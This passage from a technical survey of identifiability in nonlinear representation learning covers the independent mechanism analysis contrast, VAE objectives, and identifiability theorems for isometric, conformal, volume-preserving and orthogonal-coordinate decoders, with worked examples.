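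There are several objections to this step. In the theory of Gresele and colleagues, the data have only as many dimensions as there are factors, and in two dimensions random directions are no more likely to be orthogonal than to meet at any other angle. Unrelated factors can also have overlapping effects. The horizontal and vertical positions of a thin, tilted ellipse change the image in nearly opposite ways, although nobody tuned one to the other, and a finer grid of pixels would leave the angle between the Jacobian columns almost unchanged. Sometimes the effects really are tuned to each other. Gresele and colleagues give the example of a concert hall designed so that every listener hears performers on all parts of the stage about equally well, which makes the columns more alike.

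Another argument for orthogonal columns in the decoder Jacobian is based on interventions that change the distribution of each factor separately. If the columns are orthogonal, the KL divergence between the old and new data distributions is a sum with one term for each factor. But KL divergence stays the same under any invertible map, so when the factors are independent, it splits this way for every invertible decoder and gives no reason to prefer orthogonal columns.

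### The IMA contrast

To measure how far a decoder is from satisfying the condition, we can compare two volumes. The columns c₁, …, c_d of the Jacobian span a slanted box with volume √det(JᵀJ). We can build up this volume by multiplying the length of c₁ by the length of the part of c₂ that is perpendicular to c₁, then by the part of c₃ that is perpendicular to both, and so on. Each perpendicular part is at most as long as the whole column, and equally long only if the column is already perpendicular to the earlier ones. This proves Hadamard's inequality,

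√det(JᵀJ) ≤ ‖c₁‖ ‖c₂‖ ⋯ ‖c_d‖,

and taking logarithms gives the local IMA contrast:

c(g, z) = Σ_i ln ‖c_i‖ − ½ ln det(JᵀJ) ≥ 0.

The local contrast is zero exactly when the columns of the Jacobian at z are orthogonal. The global contrast C is its average over the latent distribution. Gresele and colleagues defined the contrast for square Jacobians, with ln |det J| as the second term. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) introduced the form with JᵀJ, which also works when the data have more dimensions than the latents.

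For the decoder with singular values 3 and 1, rotated by 45 degrees,

JᵀJ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]].

The product of the column lengths is 5 and the volume is √(25 − 16) = 3, so the contrast is ln(5/3) ≈ 0.51. For two columns, the contrast always equals −ln |sin φ|, where φ is the angle between them, here about 37 degrees. The contrast is zero before the rotation.

The contrast also quantifies the problem with random directions in low dimensions. Two random columns in the plane have an average contrast of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which is higher than in this example. The average is about 5 for ten random columns in ten dimensions, where each pair is fairly close to perpendicular but the many small deviations add up.

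Reordering the latent coordinates or stretching each one separately does not change the contrast. Stretching coordinate i multiplies column i of the Jacobian by some number, which adds the same amount to both terms, so their difference stays the same. These are exactly the changes allowed under the definition of identifiability. Rotating the data space also leaves the contrast unchanged, because rotation preserves lengths and angles.

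Rescaling individual data dimensions does change the contrast. In the lamp example, where we observe the sum and difference of two brightnesses, the true decoder has columns (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a contrast of zero. If we record the difference in units half as large, the columns become (1, 2) and (1, −2) and the contrast rises to ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22, even though the lamps and their effect on the light are unchanged. Whether a decoder satisfies IMA therefore depends partly on how we measure the data, such as how a camera converts brightness to pixel values.

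### Which spurious solutions have a positive contrast

Gresele and colleagues proved that the contrast rules out the Darmois construction whenever at least two observed variables are dependent. The construction processes the variables in order, so the Jacobian of the spurious decoder is triangular, and the only non-zero entry in its last column is at the bottom. If the columns were orthogonal, every other column would have a zero in the bottom row. Repeating the argument for the remaining columns shows that only the diagonal entries could be non-zero. Each observed variable would then depend on just one of the independent coordinates, so the observed variables would be independent of each other, which contradicts the assumption.

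For the spurious "total" and "share" coordinates in the lamp example, the local contrast is ½ ln(1 + (2y₂ − 1)²). Its average is about 0.13, compared with zero for the true decoder, so we could use it to reject a solution that we could not reject from the likelihood alone.

The contrast can rule out the Darmois construction only if the observed variables are dependent. When the ball's position on the field follows an isotropic Gaussian, x and y are independent, and the Darmois construction stretches each one separately. Its contrast is then zero, like that of the polar decoder.

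Gresele and colleagues show a weaker result for the construction that Locatello and colleagues used, which stretches the factors into Gaussians, rotates them and undoes the stretching. The contrast is positive if the true decoder is a conformal map and the rotation moves the axis of at least one non-Gaussian factor to a direction that is not an axis. A conformal map preserves angles, so its Jacobian columns are orthogonal and have equal lengths at each point, and applying it after another map leaves that other map's contrast unchanged. The stretching and unstretching normally make the construction's Jacobian columns non-orthogonal, but equal-variance Gaussian factors need no stretching, so rotating them keeps the columns orthogonal. The theorem does not cover the polar decoder, which is not conformal because its columns have lengths 1 and r.

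These results cover only two families of spurious solutions. Gresele and colleagues did not prove that orthogonality makes the factors identifiable, a question later work studied. The results also depend on the true decoder having orthogonal columns. For example, the linear decoder A, whose columns (3, 4) and (0, 5) are not orthogonal, has a contrast of 0.51, while its spurious rotation B has a contrast of zero.

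### Recovering factors with the contrast

In most of their experiments, Gresele and colleagues used independent uniform factors and random Möbius transformations as the true decoders. Möbius transformations are conformal maps composed of shifts, rotations, rescalings and inversions. For each of 1,000 such decoders in two dimensions, they trained a normalizing flow with a triangular Jacobian to learn the Darmois solution from samples. The solution's contrast was clearly above zero every time. In experiments with up to ten dimensions, the contrast generally increased with dimension.

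They also tested true decoders that violate IMA, using random neural networks with five inputs and five outputs. The true decoder's contrast grew as the number of layers increased from two to four, but the Darmois solution's contrast was usually still higher. Comparing the two contrasts can therefore favour the true decoder even when its own contrast is not zero.

To recover the factors, they trained flows with unrestricted Jacobians to maximise

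average log-likelihood − λC,

setting λ to 0, 0.5 or 1 and training 50 models for each value, with five and with seven factors. Most models fitted the data well at every λ. Those trained with the penalty recovered the factors better, as measured by both the MCC and the nonlinear Amari distance, and it made little difference whether λ was 0.5 or 1. Since the models without the penalty fitted about as well, the improvement came from choosing better among solutions that the likelihood could hardly distinguish. But the true decoders were all conformal, a much stronger condition than column orthogonality, so the experiment leaves open how well the penalty works for maps like the polar decoder.

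Sliwa, Ghosh and colleagues ran a wider set of tests in *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022). The contrast distinguished true from spurious solutions in a broad range of cases. The penalty still helped when the true decoder mildly violated the assumption, and it worked better than weight decay, a standard method that penalizes large network weights.

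### The gap between the VAE objective and the likelihood

Gresele and colleagues explicitly added the IMA contrast to the likelihood. In *Embrace the Gap*, Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues argue that the training objective of a VAE with very little decoder noise includes this term automatically.

For the linear decoder with JᵀJ = [[5, 4], [4, 5]], the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood under a diagonal posterior grows from the earlier 0.29 nats as the noise variance σ² falls.

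| Noise variance | Gap between ELBO and log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.507 |
| Limit at 0 | 0.511 |

As the posterior shrinks towards a point, the gap between the ELBO and the exact log-likelihood converges to the IMA contrast, whereas earlier work by Nielsen and colleagues had argued that it vanishes. The gap remains because the true posterior keeps its tilted shape as it shrinks, and the best diagonal approximation shrinks with it. The KL divergence between two Gaussians does not change when both shrink by the same factor.

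The main theorem of Reizinger and colleagues extends this to nonlinear decoders. If the encoder is the best possible for a given decoder g, then

ELBO(x) = log p(x) − c(g, z) + O(σ²),  with z = g⁻¹(x),

where O(σ²) stands for an error at most proportional to σ². Before proving it, they show that the encoder's mean approaches g⁻¹(x) and its variances approach zero, which earlier papers had assumed without proof. The theorem requires

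- independent latent coordinates with a smooth, log-concave prior, such as a Gaussian, that covers the whole real line,
- a diagonal Gaussian posterior and decoder noise with the same variance in every data dimension,
- an encoder flexible enough to output the best mean and variances for every x, and
- an invertible decoder with as many data dimensions as latents, where both the decoder and its inverse have bounded first and second derivatives.

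Images violate the last of these, because they have far more pixels than factors.

They tested the formula by fixing a VAE's decoder to a true decoder whose Jacobian had non-orthogonal columns and training only the encoder. As they reduced the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.00001, the ELBO approached the log-likelihood minus the contrast.

Reizinger and colleagues also tested whether this helps to recover the factors. With three-dimensional Möbius transformations as true decoders, less noise gave a lower contrast and a higher MCC. They then applied a volume-preserving linear map to the data, which made the columns of the true decoder's Jacobian non-orthogonal. The MCC fell as the true decoder's contrast rose. This is stronger evidence for the role of orthogonality than success on Möbius data alone, because recovery got worse when the assumption failed.

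They also trained an ordinary VAE on sprite images with four factors. The best model had correlations of 0.996 for horizontal position, 0.989 for vertical position, 0.989 for colour and 0.933 for size. During training, the MCC rose as the contrast fell. They left out shape, which is discrete, and rotation, whose symmetries cause problems. They suspect the model succeeded because they chose data whose true decoder approximately satisfies IMA, which was probably not true of the datasets used by Locatello and colleagues.

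For a β-VAE, the theorem applies as βσ² approaches zero, so if the noise is fixed, it applies to small values of β. Practitioners who want disentanglement usually raise β instead. Reizinger and colleagues leave open whether their limit matches common practice.

### Allen's objections to the proof

In an appendix to his 2026 paper, Allen argues that the proof of this theorem is invalid, and lists three errors. One step uses the inequality

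|‖a‖² − ‖b‖²| ≤ ‖a − b‖²,

which is false. For the numbers a = 3 and b = 2, the left side is 5 and the right side is 1. The next step relies on ‖a − b‖² ≤ ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², which omits a cross term and fails for a = 1 and b = −1. Allen's last objection is that the proof drops a constant K, which bounds the decoder's second and higher derivatives, without justification.

Some of the objections are more serious than others. The theorem does assume bounded second derivatives, so dropping K may be easier to justify than Allen suggests. Doubling the right side of the second inequality makes it true and would change only the constants in the error bound. Correcting the first inequality requires the larger bound ‖a − b‖(‖a‖ + ‖b‖), which shrinks more slowly as the noise falls, so a repaired proof might give a slower rate of convergence than O(σ²).

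The limit itself is probably right. It is exact for linear decoders, and a smooth decoder is almost linear across a sufficiently narrow posterior. The fixed-decoder experiment also agrees with it. Still, until someone publishes a corrected proof, the nonlinear result is better treated as a well-supported approximation than as a theorem.

### Random columns in high dimensions

Images have many more pixels than factors, and there the argument from random directions is much stronger. Ghosh and colleagues made it precise. They consider a linear decoder whose d columns are independent random draws from a distribution over n-dimensional space that favours no direction. For n much larger than d, the probability that its contrast is at most ε is at least

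1 − d² exp(−κ(n − 1)ε²/d²),

where κ is a constant. The proof uses Lévy's lemma, according to which a smooth function of a random direction in a high-dimensional space is rarely far from its average. Here the function is the dot product of two columns, whose average is zero. The average contrast is roughly d(d − 1)/(4n), so for five factors and images of 64 × 64 pixels it is only about 0.001.

A nonlinear decoder can be built by cutting each latent axis into short intervals and drawing a new random column for each interval. As z_i crosses an interval, the data move in a straight line along that interval's column. The decoder sums these movements over all coordinates, and a final step smooths the corners. The same bound on the IMA contrast holds.

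This supports IMA in one respect. The Jacobian columns of a random decoder are typically nearly orthogonal, though very unlikely to be exactly so, and Ghosh and colleagues did not build orthogonality into their sampling procedure.

Even when high dimensions make the columns of the true decoder's Jacobian nearly orthogonal, spurious decoders generally do not satisfy the condition, so it can still distinguish between them. A spurious decoder g ∘ f⁻¹ generates the same surface of images as the true decoder g, so its Jacobian is JM, where J is the Jacobian of g and M is the d × d Jacobian of f⁻¹. If the columns of J are perpendicular and equally long, the contrast of JM equals that of M, and adding pixels does not reduce it. The exception is a model with Gaussian factors, where M can be a rotation. Both contrasts are then close to zero, and the small difference between them is weak evidence of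 which decoder is true.

The sampling procedure is a more serious weakness, because it produces decoders unlike those that generate images. Each decoder is a sum of functions of one coordinate. The Hessian Penalty favours this form, which cannot represent even a sprite's horizontal and vertical position. The procedure also draws the columns for neighbouring intervals independently, so the direction of a factor's effect turns by nearly 90 degrees from one interval to the next. In real images, many factors move or reshape the same edges, so their columns can overlap strongly at any resolution. Ghosh and colleagues present their procedure as one possible way to sample decoders. Their result shows that IMA follows from a particular kind of randomness, but whether real factors have that randomness has to be tested empirically.

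Ghosh and colleagues' results on spurious solutions also need stronger conditions than the earlier ones. The Darmois construction does not work directly, because applying it to n pixels would give n coordinates instead of d. They instead rotate the true factors and apply the construction to the result. Their proof that this spurious solution has a positive contrast requires the true decoder to be conformal and at most one factor to be Gaussian. When there were as many observed variables as factors, dependence between the observed variables was enough.

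### Concepts in trained encoders

Orthogonality can also help to interpret a network already trained for another purpose. Concept discovery methods search the space of an encoder's output vectors, called embeddings, for interpretable properties such as an object's shape or colour. Different searches may find different concepts, so identifiability is a problem here too.

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022), Leemann and colleagues study when concepts can be recovered from a trained model. If the true concepts are independent, results from independent component analysis (ICA) carry over. For dependent concepts, they propose two criteria based on how each concept relates to the input. One is an IMA criterion, and the other is stricter and requires the concepts to have disjoint effects. They prove that the concepts can be recovered up to order and scale under either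 criterion. Their methods outperformed the alternatives on autoencoders trained on correlated data, on encoders trained for classification, and on the bird photographs in CUB-200-2011. The proofs cover only a subset of the decoders that satisfy IMA, but they do not require statistical independence, which Gresele and colleagues had assumed alongside orthogonality.

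## Which decoders are identifiable: isometries, conformal maps and orthogonal maps, 2021 to 2025

Gresele and colleagues proved that requiring the Jacobian's columns to be orthogonal rules out two families of spurious solutions, but infinitely many others exist. To rule out all of them, we must show that if two admissible decoders g and g̃ produce the same data distribution, the map g̃⁻¹ ∘ g can only reorder and stretch the coordinates. Whether this holds depends on how the decoder class constrains JᵀJ. All the results in the table assume statistically independent factors.

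| Decoders | Condition | Are the factors identifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometries | JᵀJ is the identity | Yes, if the factors are non-Gaussian |
| Conformal maps | JᵀJ is a scalar function times the identity | Yes, if at most one factor is Gaussian, with extra conditions in two dimensions |
| Orthogonal coordinate maps | JᵀJ is diagonal | Locally; the full question was still open in 2022 |
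| Volume-preserving maps | JᵀJ has determinant 1 | No |
| Unrestricted maps | None | No |

Every local isometry is conformal, and every conformal map is an orthogonal coordinate map. Composing or inverting local isometries gives another local isometry, so the map from one isometric decoder's latents to another's is itself an isometry. The same holds for conformal and volume-preserving maps, but not for orthogonal coordinate maps. For example, a 45-degree rotation and a map that doubles x₁ both have Jacobians with orthogonal columns, but rotating and then doubling gives a Jacobian with columns proportional to (2, 1) and (−2, 1), which are not perpendicular. When two decoders are orthogonal coordinate maps, the map between their latents therefore need not be an orthogonal coordinate map, which makes this case much harder.

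### Local isometries

A local isometry preserves the length of every small step in latent space, so the columns c₁, …, c_d of its Jacobian are perpendicular and have length 1. If the data have only as many dimensions as there are factors, this leaves almost no freedom. Each dot product c_i · c_j is constant, so its derivative with respect to any coordinate z_k is zero:

∂_k c_i · c_j + c_i · ∂_k c_j = 0.

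By this equation, T_kij = ∂_k c_i · c_j changes sign when its last two indices are swapped. Swapping the first two leaves it unchanged, because c_i = ∂_i g and the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Alternating between the two swaps, three times each, restores the original order of the indices but reverses the sign, so T must be zero. The derivatives of the columns are therefore perpendicular to all d columns, and in d dimensions only the zero vector is. So J is constant and the map is a rigid motion (a rotation or reflection followed by a shift). Hyvärinen and colleagues conclude that local isometries are not a meaningful basis for nonlinear ICA when the data and the factors have the same dimension.

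Images have many more dimensions than factors, so the derivatives of the Jacobian's columns can point away from the surface on which the images lie. The surface can then bend without stretching, as when the decoder (cos z₁, sin z₁, z₂) rolls a flat sheet into a cylinder. However the surface bends, two isometric decoders for it differ only by a rigid motion of the latent space, because the map from one d-dimensional latent space to the other is a local isometry. This reduces the nonlinear problem to finding an unknown rotation, which linear ICA can do if the factors are non-Gaussian.

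Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, proved that two existing algorithms, run in sequence, recover the factors in this way from unlimited data. The first, Hessian eigenmaps, finds coordinates in which the surface is flat. It applies PCA to each image's nearest neighbours to get local coordinates, uses these to build a matrix that measures how much a function on the surface curves, and looks for the functions that curve least. Those with no curvature are constants and linear functions of the isometric coordinates. The second, a linear ICA algorithm called FastICA, then separates the factors.

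The theorem also covers decoders that become isometric after we stretch each factor separately and then apply an invertible matrix. Some of these decoders have Jacobian columns that are not orthogonal. For example, the two position columns of the thin, tilted ellipse are far from perpendicular, but their lengths and the angle between them stay the same wherever the ellipse is inside the frame. JᵀJ is therefore constant, and a linear change of coordinates turns it into the identity. The theorem does not cover the polar decoder for the ball on the field, because stretching r and θ separately and then mixing them linearly cannot produce the field's flat coordinates, x and y.

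Horan and colleagues list seven kinds of data that meet the conditions. Five come from earlier work by Donoho and Grimes, including simple black objects that move or pivot on a white background and a cartoon face with movable eyebrows, eyelids and lips. The other two are aligned face photographs, where the factors are the colours of the hair, eyes and mouth, and gene expression data, where each factor activates its own set of genes. In these two cases, JᵀJ is diagonal, and stretching each factor separately makes it the identity.

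### Tests on generated images

To test the method on realistic images with known factors, Horan and colleagues used StyleGAN2 to generate eight sets of 3,000 images each. In each set, they varied two w-space directions found by GANSpace, such as the pose and fur colour of a cat or the viewpoint and colour of a car, and kept the others fixed. They drew the two settings independently from uniform distributions.

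The method recovered both factors in all eight sets. For one set of cats, its MCC was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for IRMAE, an autoencoder that favours low-dimensional codes. Across the eight sets, the autoencoders did no better than PCA. The two algorithms took about seven seconds per set, whereas an autoencoder took over an hour to train.

These results do not show that a well-tuned VAE would have failed. The posteriors of the two-coordinate VAE collapsed to the prior, so its latent coordinates carried almost no information about the images, and the researchers say their search over settings was not exhaustive. The images may also have been unusually favourable, because StyleGAN2's training includes a penalty that encourages equal steps in w-space to change the image by equal amounts, which is close to local isometry, and the factors in this test were straight lines in w-space.

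A simpler test showed why it matters that the theorem allows stretching. Horan and colleagues generated squares that varied in colour and in position along a diagonal. A small change in colour altered the image much more than a small change in position, so the decoder was not isometric until they rescaled the factors. Hessian eigenmaps followed by ICA had an MCC of 0.997. Laplacian eigenmaps, a related algorithm that is sensitive to the scale of each factor, scored 0.50.

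Hessian eigenmaps assigns coordinates to the images in the data set but provides neither a decoder nor a way to encode new images. Horan and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder to match those coordinates. The autoencoder also separated the factors almost perfectly, though it needed more training than an ordinary one to reconstruct images equally well. The larger obstacle is the amount of data needed, which grows exponentially with the number of factors if coverage is to stay equally dense. Covering two factors took 3,000 images. With sparser data, sampling noise can cause the algorithm to produce incorrect results.

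### Conformal maps and Liouville's theorem

A conformal decoder can also enlarge or shrink the image surface by different amounts in different places, as long as it does so equally in every direction at each point. Buchholz and colleagues proved that the factors are still identifiable up to order, sign, shifts and one common scale if there are at least three factors, at most one is Gaussian, and their densities meet mild smoothness conditions.

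The dictionary between two conformal decoders is a conformal map from d-dimensional space to itself. For d ≥ 3, Liouville showed in 1850 that there are very few of these. All of them have the form

f(z) = b + αA(z − a)/|z − a|^ε,

where a and b are fixed points, α is a number, A is a rotation or reflection, and ε is either 0 or 2. If ε = 0, the map is linear apart from a shift, and the theorem for linear ICA applies. If ε = 2, the map includes an inversion, which sends a point at distance r from the centre a to distance 1/r in the same direction.

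It remains to show that an inversion cannot turn one set of independent factors into another. If the factors are bounded, they fill a box. An inversion turns a flat face into part of a sphere unless the plane of the face passes through the centre of the inversion, so it cannot turn one box into another. If the factors are unbounded, requiring independence both before and after the inversion leads to a differential equation for the densities. The only solutions that satisfy all the requirements are powers of z_i, and these cannot be probability densities because their integrals are infinite.

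Liouville's theorem is an example of rigidity, where a condition on the derivatives at each point determines the shape of the whole map. Counting equations shows why dimension matters. JᵀJ has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, and conformality leaves one number free. This gives five equations for the map's three component functions when d = 3, but only two equations for two functions when d = 2.

In two dimensions, every complex function with a non-zero derivative is conformal. For instance, squaring a complex number gives the map (z₁² − z₂², 2z₁z₂), whose Jacobian has perpendicular columns of equal length, (2z₁, 2z₂) and (−2z₂, 2z₁). Some conformal maps even take the inside of one rectangle to the inside of another with different proportions, so comparing the rectangles' shapes is no longer enough.

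Buchholz and colleagues therefore look at the corners. They assume that each factor lies in a bounded interval, where its density stays between two positive numbers. A conformal map that takes a corner of one rectangle to a point in the middle of a side of the other has to open a 90-degree angle into a straight line, as squaring does at the origin. Such a map shrinks areas near the corner by a factor that goes to zero, so the density would grow without limit, which the assumption forbids. A map that takes a point in the middle of a side to a corner would make the density fall to zero, which is also forbidden. Corners must therefore go to corners, and the Schwarz–Christoffel formula, which describes all conformal maps from a disc to a polygon, then implies that the dictionary is linear. Since it takes one rectangle to another, it can only reorder, flip, shift and rescale the coordinates. The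 1999 result of Hyvärinen and Pajunen had left a rotation undetermined and required one known point.

With three or more factors, the theorem also extends to decoders that stretch each factor separately before applying a conformal map. Buchholz and colleagues note that a similar extension is possible in two dimensions. The polar decoder belongs to this larger class, because replacing r with its logarithm s gives (e^s cos θ, e^s sin θ), whose Jacobian columns both have length e^s. The extended theorem has to exclude data that a conformal decoder could have produced from two or more Gaussian factors. For example, if the ball's position has a round Gaussian distribution, both (x, y) and (r, θ) fit the data.

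### Volume-preserving maps

Requiring the decoder to preserve volume adds only one equation, det J = 1, when the data and the factors have the same dimension. Buchholz and colleagues proved that this is not enough, even if we know the distribution of the factors exactly. Given a smooth density p(z) for two factors, imagine a fluid that flows with velocity

(∂₂p, −∂₁p).

The fluid moves along the contour lines of p, so every point stays at the same density. Its velocity field has divergence ∂₁∂₂p − ∂₂∂₁p = 0, so the flow preserves area. Running the flow for any length of time therefore gives a map that preserves area and the distribution of the factors but generally mixes the factors. For a round Gaussian, the flow is a rotation whose speed depends on the radius. With more than two factors, the same construction works for any pair.

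In the language of continuum mechanics, a local isometry moves space like a rigid solid, whereas a volume-preserving map can stir it like an incompressible fluid. In three or more dimensions, for any two finite sets of points of the same size, some volume-preserving map takes one set to the other. Labelling a finite number of images would therefore not determine the decoder either.

### Why excluding Gaussian factors is not enough

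Orthogonal coordinate maps are much more varied than conformal ones. With four factors, for example, we can apply any two-dimensional conformal map to the first pair and any other to the second, and the Jacobian of the combined map has orthogonal columns. We can also stretch each factor however we like, because this only changes the lengths of the columns.

Because of this freedom to stretch, no condition on the distribution of the factors alone can guarantee identifiability. Suppose that u₁ and u₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the decoder stretches each of them separately into a standard Gaussian. Its Jacobian is diagonal, and the data follow a round Gaussian. Rotating the data by 45 degrees changes neither their distribution nor the angles between the Jacobian's columns, so the rotated decoder fits equally well. But its coordinates mix u₁ and u₂, although neither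 factor is Gaussian. Excluding Gaussian factors was enough for linear and conformal decoders, but for orthogonal coordinate maps we have to exclude Gaussian data, which is a condition on the factors and the decoder together.

Excluding Gaussian data is still not enough. Buchholz and colleagues constructed spurious solutions for any data distribution that is smooth and looks the same in every direction. The construction uses polar coordinates and is easiest to picture in three dimensions. Describe each data point by its distance r from the centre, its longitude φ and its angle θ from the north pole. Changing each of these moves the point in a perpendicular direction, with column lengths 1, r sin θ and r. A small box in these coordinates has volume r² sin θ times the product of its sides, so if the data have density p(r), the density of (r, φ, θ) is

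p(r) r² sin θ.

This is a product of functions of one coordinate each, so r, φ and θ are independent, and we can stretch each to be uniform.

But the choice of north pole was arbitrary. Suppose we put it on the old equator, at longitude zero. The new coordinates are also independent and also give orthogonal columns, because the data look the same from every direction. They are related to the old ones by

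cos θ′ = sin θ cos φ,

so the new angle from the pole depends on both the old angle and the old longitude. The data cannot tell us which pole is the right one. In two dimensions, rotating the data only changes where the angle starts, so this construction does not mix r and θ.

Buchholz and colleagues do not consider this a general obstacle to identifiability. Perfectly round data are a special case, as Gaussian factors are in linear ICA, and the decoder has a defect at the edge of its domain. After stretching, the latent space is the open cube, where each coordinate lies strictly between 0 and 1. The decoder is invertible there, but not on the closed cube, which includes the faces. It maps two opposite faces to the same points, because longitudes 0 and 360 degrees are the same. The face θ = 0 collapses onto a line, because longitude has no meaning at the pole, and if the data reach the centre,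 the face r = 0 collapses to a point. Requiring the decoder to be invertible on the closed cube would exclude these solutions, but it would also exclude some reasonable decoders, such as one for a sprite that can rotate through a full circle and so looks the same at 0 and 360 degrees.

For unrestricted decoders, a single map, such as a radius-dependent rotation, scrambles the factors of every decoder. Buchholz and colleagues show that no such map exists for orthogonal coordinate maps, because only reordering and stretching the coordinates before decoding keeps the columns of the Jacobian orthogonal for every such decoder. A spurious solution therefore has to be tailored to a particular decoder, though many decoders could still have one.

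### Local identifiability of orthogonal maps

Their main positive result concerns gradual changes to the decoder. Take the factors to be uniform on the unit cube, again without loss of generality. Let g be the true decoder, and let g_t be a family of decoders that changes smoothly with t and starts at g₀ = g. Suppose that every g_t

- has orthogonal columns,
- produces the same data distribution as g, and
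- equals g in a thin layer next to the faces of the cube.

Then g_t = g for every t, so we cannot gradually deform the interior of an orthogonal coordinate map into a spurious solution.

The proof tracks how the map g_t⁻¹ ∘ g changes with t. This map takes each latent vector to the one that g_t decodes to the same image, so at t = 0 it is the identity. As t increases from 0, the point z moves with initial velocity X(z) = (X₁, …, X_d). The aim is to show that X is zero.

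Since every g_t produces the same data distribution, the dictionary preserves the uniform distribution on the cube. The points must therefore move like an incompressible fluid:

∂₁X₁ + … + ∂_dX_d = 0.

Orthogonality gives another set of equations. Write a_i for the squared length of column i of the Jacobian of g. For the columns to remain perpendicular as the points start to move, every pair i ≠ j must satisfy

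a_i ∂_jX_i + a_j ∂_iX_j = 0.

We can use this equation to test a swirl. Suppose g leaves the unit square unchanged, so that a₁ = a₂ = 1, and the points rotate around its centre at a speed ω(r) that depends on the radius. With x and y measured from the centre, the velocity is (−ω(r)y, ω(r)x), and the left side of the equation is ω′(r)(x² − y²)/r. This is zero everywhere only if ω is constant, and that constant must be zero because the swirl has to leave the edge of the square in place.

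To deal with every possible deformation at once, divide the orthogonality equation by a_j, differentiate with respect to z_j and add up the results for all j ≠ i. Incompressibility simplifies the sum, leaving

∂_i²X_i = Σ_{j≠i} ∂_j((a_i/a_j) ∂_jX_i).

This is a wave equation with z_i as time. With two factors, it describes a vibrating string, where the other coordinate is the position along the string and the stiffness varies from place to place. The dictionary leaves all points near the faces of the cube in place, so the string starts at rest, with no displacement, and its ends never move. By a standard uniqueness theorem, the string then never moves, so X_i is zero throughout the cube. The same argument works for every i and at every later t, so the dictionary never changes.

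Buchholz and colleagues also prove a version in which the true decoder changes over time. If the decoder depends analytically on time t (as a power series), and we know it completely at the start and near the faces of the cube at all times, then the changing data distribution determines the rest of it.

They illustrated this version with two tests on two-dimensional data, one with a decoder that gradually rotated and one with a changing polar decoder. They used a normalizing flow because, unlike a VAE, it has no built-in bias towards orthogonal Jacobian columns. They trained the flow to match the true decoder at the start, then updated it in ten steps using only new samples of the data. The flow matched the changing data distribution with or without the IMA contrast as a penalty, but it recovered the factors more accurately with the penalty and drifted towards a spurious solution without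 it.

### What the local theorem leaves open

The assumption about the faces of the cube is a strong one, because it requires us to know the decoder wherever any factor is close to its smallest or largest value. Without this assumption, the wave equation can have solutions other than zero, just as a string can vibrate even if its ends are fixed. Suppose the decoder multiplies the two factors by μ₁ and μ₂ and then rotates the result. The possible velocities are combinations of standing waves,

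X₁ = sin(παz₁) cos(πmz₂), with α = mμ₁/μ₂,

where m is a positive whole number. X₁ must be zero at z₁ = 1, because points cannot leave the square, so α must also be a whole number. If μ₁/μ₂ is irrational, this never happens and no deformation is possible. If μ₁ = μ₂, it happens for every m.

Buchholz and colleagues prove that linear decoders of this kind with randomly chosen column lengths almost surely allow no gradual deformation, even if we know nothing about the decoder near the faces. They expect the same for all column lengths but could not prove it. A standing wave shows only that a deformation can begin without immediately violating the conditions, and continuing the deformation might still be impossible.

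More importantly, the theorem covers only decoders that can be reached gradually from the true one. A completely different decoder might also fit the data and have a Jacobian with orthogonal columns, with no path of such decoders connecting it to the true one. The ball with a Gaussian position, for example, has two very different solutions, Cartesian and polar coordinates. Buchholz and colleagues conjectured that the factors are identifiable for "typical" combinations of decoder and factor distribution, but they did not prove this or define "typical" precisely. They left the full identifiability of orthogonal coordinate maps open, and in 2026 Simon and colleagues claimed to settle it under added conditions.

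### Decoders that satisfy the condition only approximately

Even the complete theorems would be of little practical use if they failed under slight deviations from their assumptions. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) show that some identifiability results do fail this way. For example, piecewise linear decoders with Gaussian latents are identifiable up to a linear map, but piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including a radius-dependent rotation. Two very different decoders in this class can therefore produce almost the same data, and in practice it may be impossible to tell which one is right.

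Buchholz and Schölkopf demonstrated the problem with two Gaussian latents and a piecewise linear decoder that approximated such a rotation. They trained a VAE on the resulting data, starting from the true decoder and its inverse, but it moved away from this correct solution and learned a simple rotation instead. The data contained too little information about the true decoder to outweigh the VAE's bias toward simple maps.

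Local isometries are more robust. At any one point, the distance from J to the nearest isometry depends only on the singular values:

√((s₁ − 1)² + … + (s_d − 1)²).

Buchholz and Schölkopf combine this distance over the latent space with the corresponding distance for the inverse map, which has singular values 1/s_i, and call the result Θ. They prove that if Θ is small enough and the factors are bounded, independent and suitably non-Gaussian, one can construct estimates of the factors with

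MCC ≥ 1 − CΘ²,

where C depends on the latent distribution and the number of factors, among other things, but not on the decoder. Halving Θ therefore reduces the largest possible shortfall to a quarter.

The method chooses the most nearly isometric decoder among those that fit the data and then applies linear ICA to its latents. Its guarantee relies on a rigidity theorem from the study of elastic materials. If the Jacobian of a map from d-dimensional space to itself is close to some rotation at every point, the whole map is close to a single rigid motion. Slight changes in the rotation from point to point cannot add up to a large change while the map stays nearly isometric. For example, a swirl that turns the middle of a square by 45 degrees and leaves its edge in place has to shear the region between them, so the singular values of its Jacobian cannot all stay close to 1. The latents of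 the chosen decoder are therefore a rotated version of the true factors plus a small nonlinear error, and Buchholz and Schölkopf show that linear ICA tolerates such an error.

They also describe a setting in which decoders are nearly isometric. If each of n pixels is an independent, smooth random function of the d factors, with no preferred direction in latent space, then after rescaling, the average squared distance from J to an isometry is at most (d² + d)/n. For five factors and images of 64 × 64 pixels, that is about 0.007. However, neighbouring pixels in real images are far from independent. The setting also gives all factors about equal influence on the image, whereas a sprite's horizontal position usually affects many more pixels than a small rotation.

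The theorem does not by itself provide a working algorithm. Finding the most nearly isometric decoder is a difficult optimisation problem, and the theorem does not guarantee that ICA will find the right solution from an arbitrary starting point. The theorem also assumes that we know the data distribution and the surface of images exactly. Knowing the surface exactly matters because a theorem by Nash and Kuiper implies that an isometric map can approximate any such surface as closely as we like. Horan and colleagues cite this result as a reason to consider local isometry a mild assumption. But these approximations can be extremely wrinkled, and Buchholz and Schölkopf see them as a problem. If we know the surface only approximately, we also need a penalty on higher derivatives to exclude the wrinkled maps.

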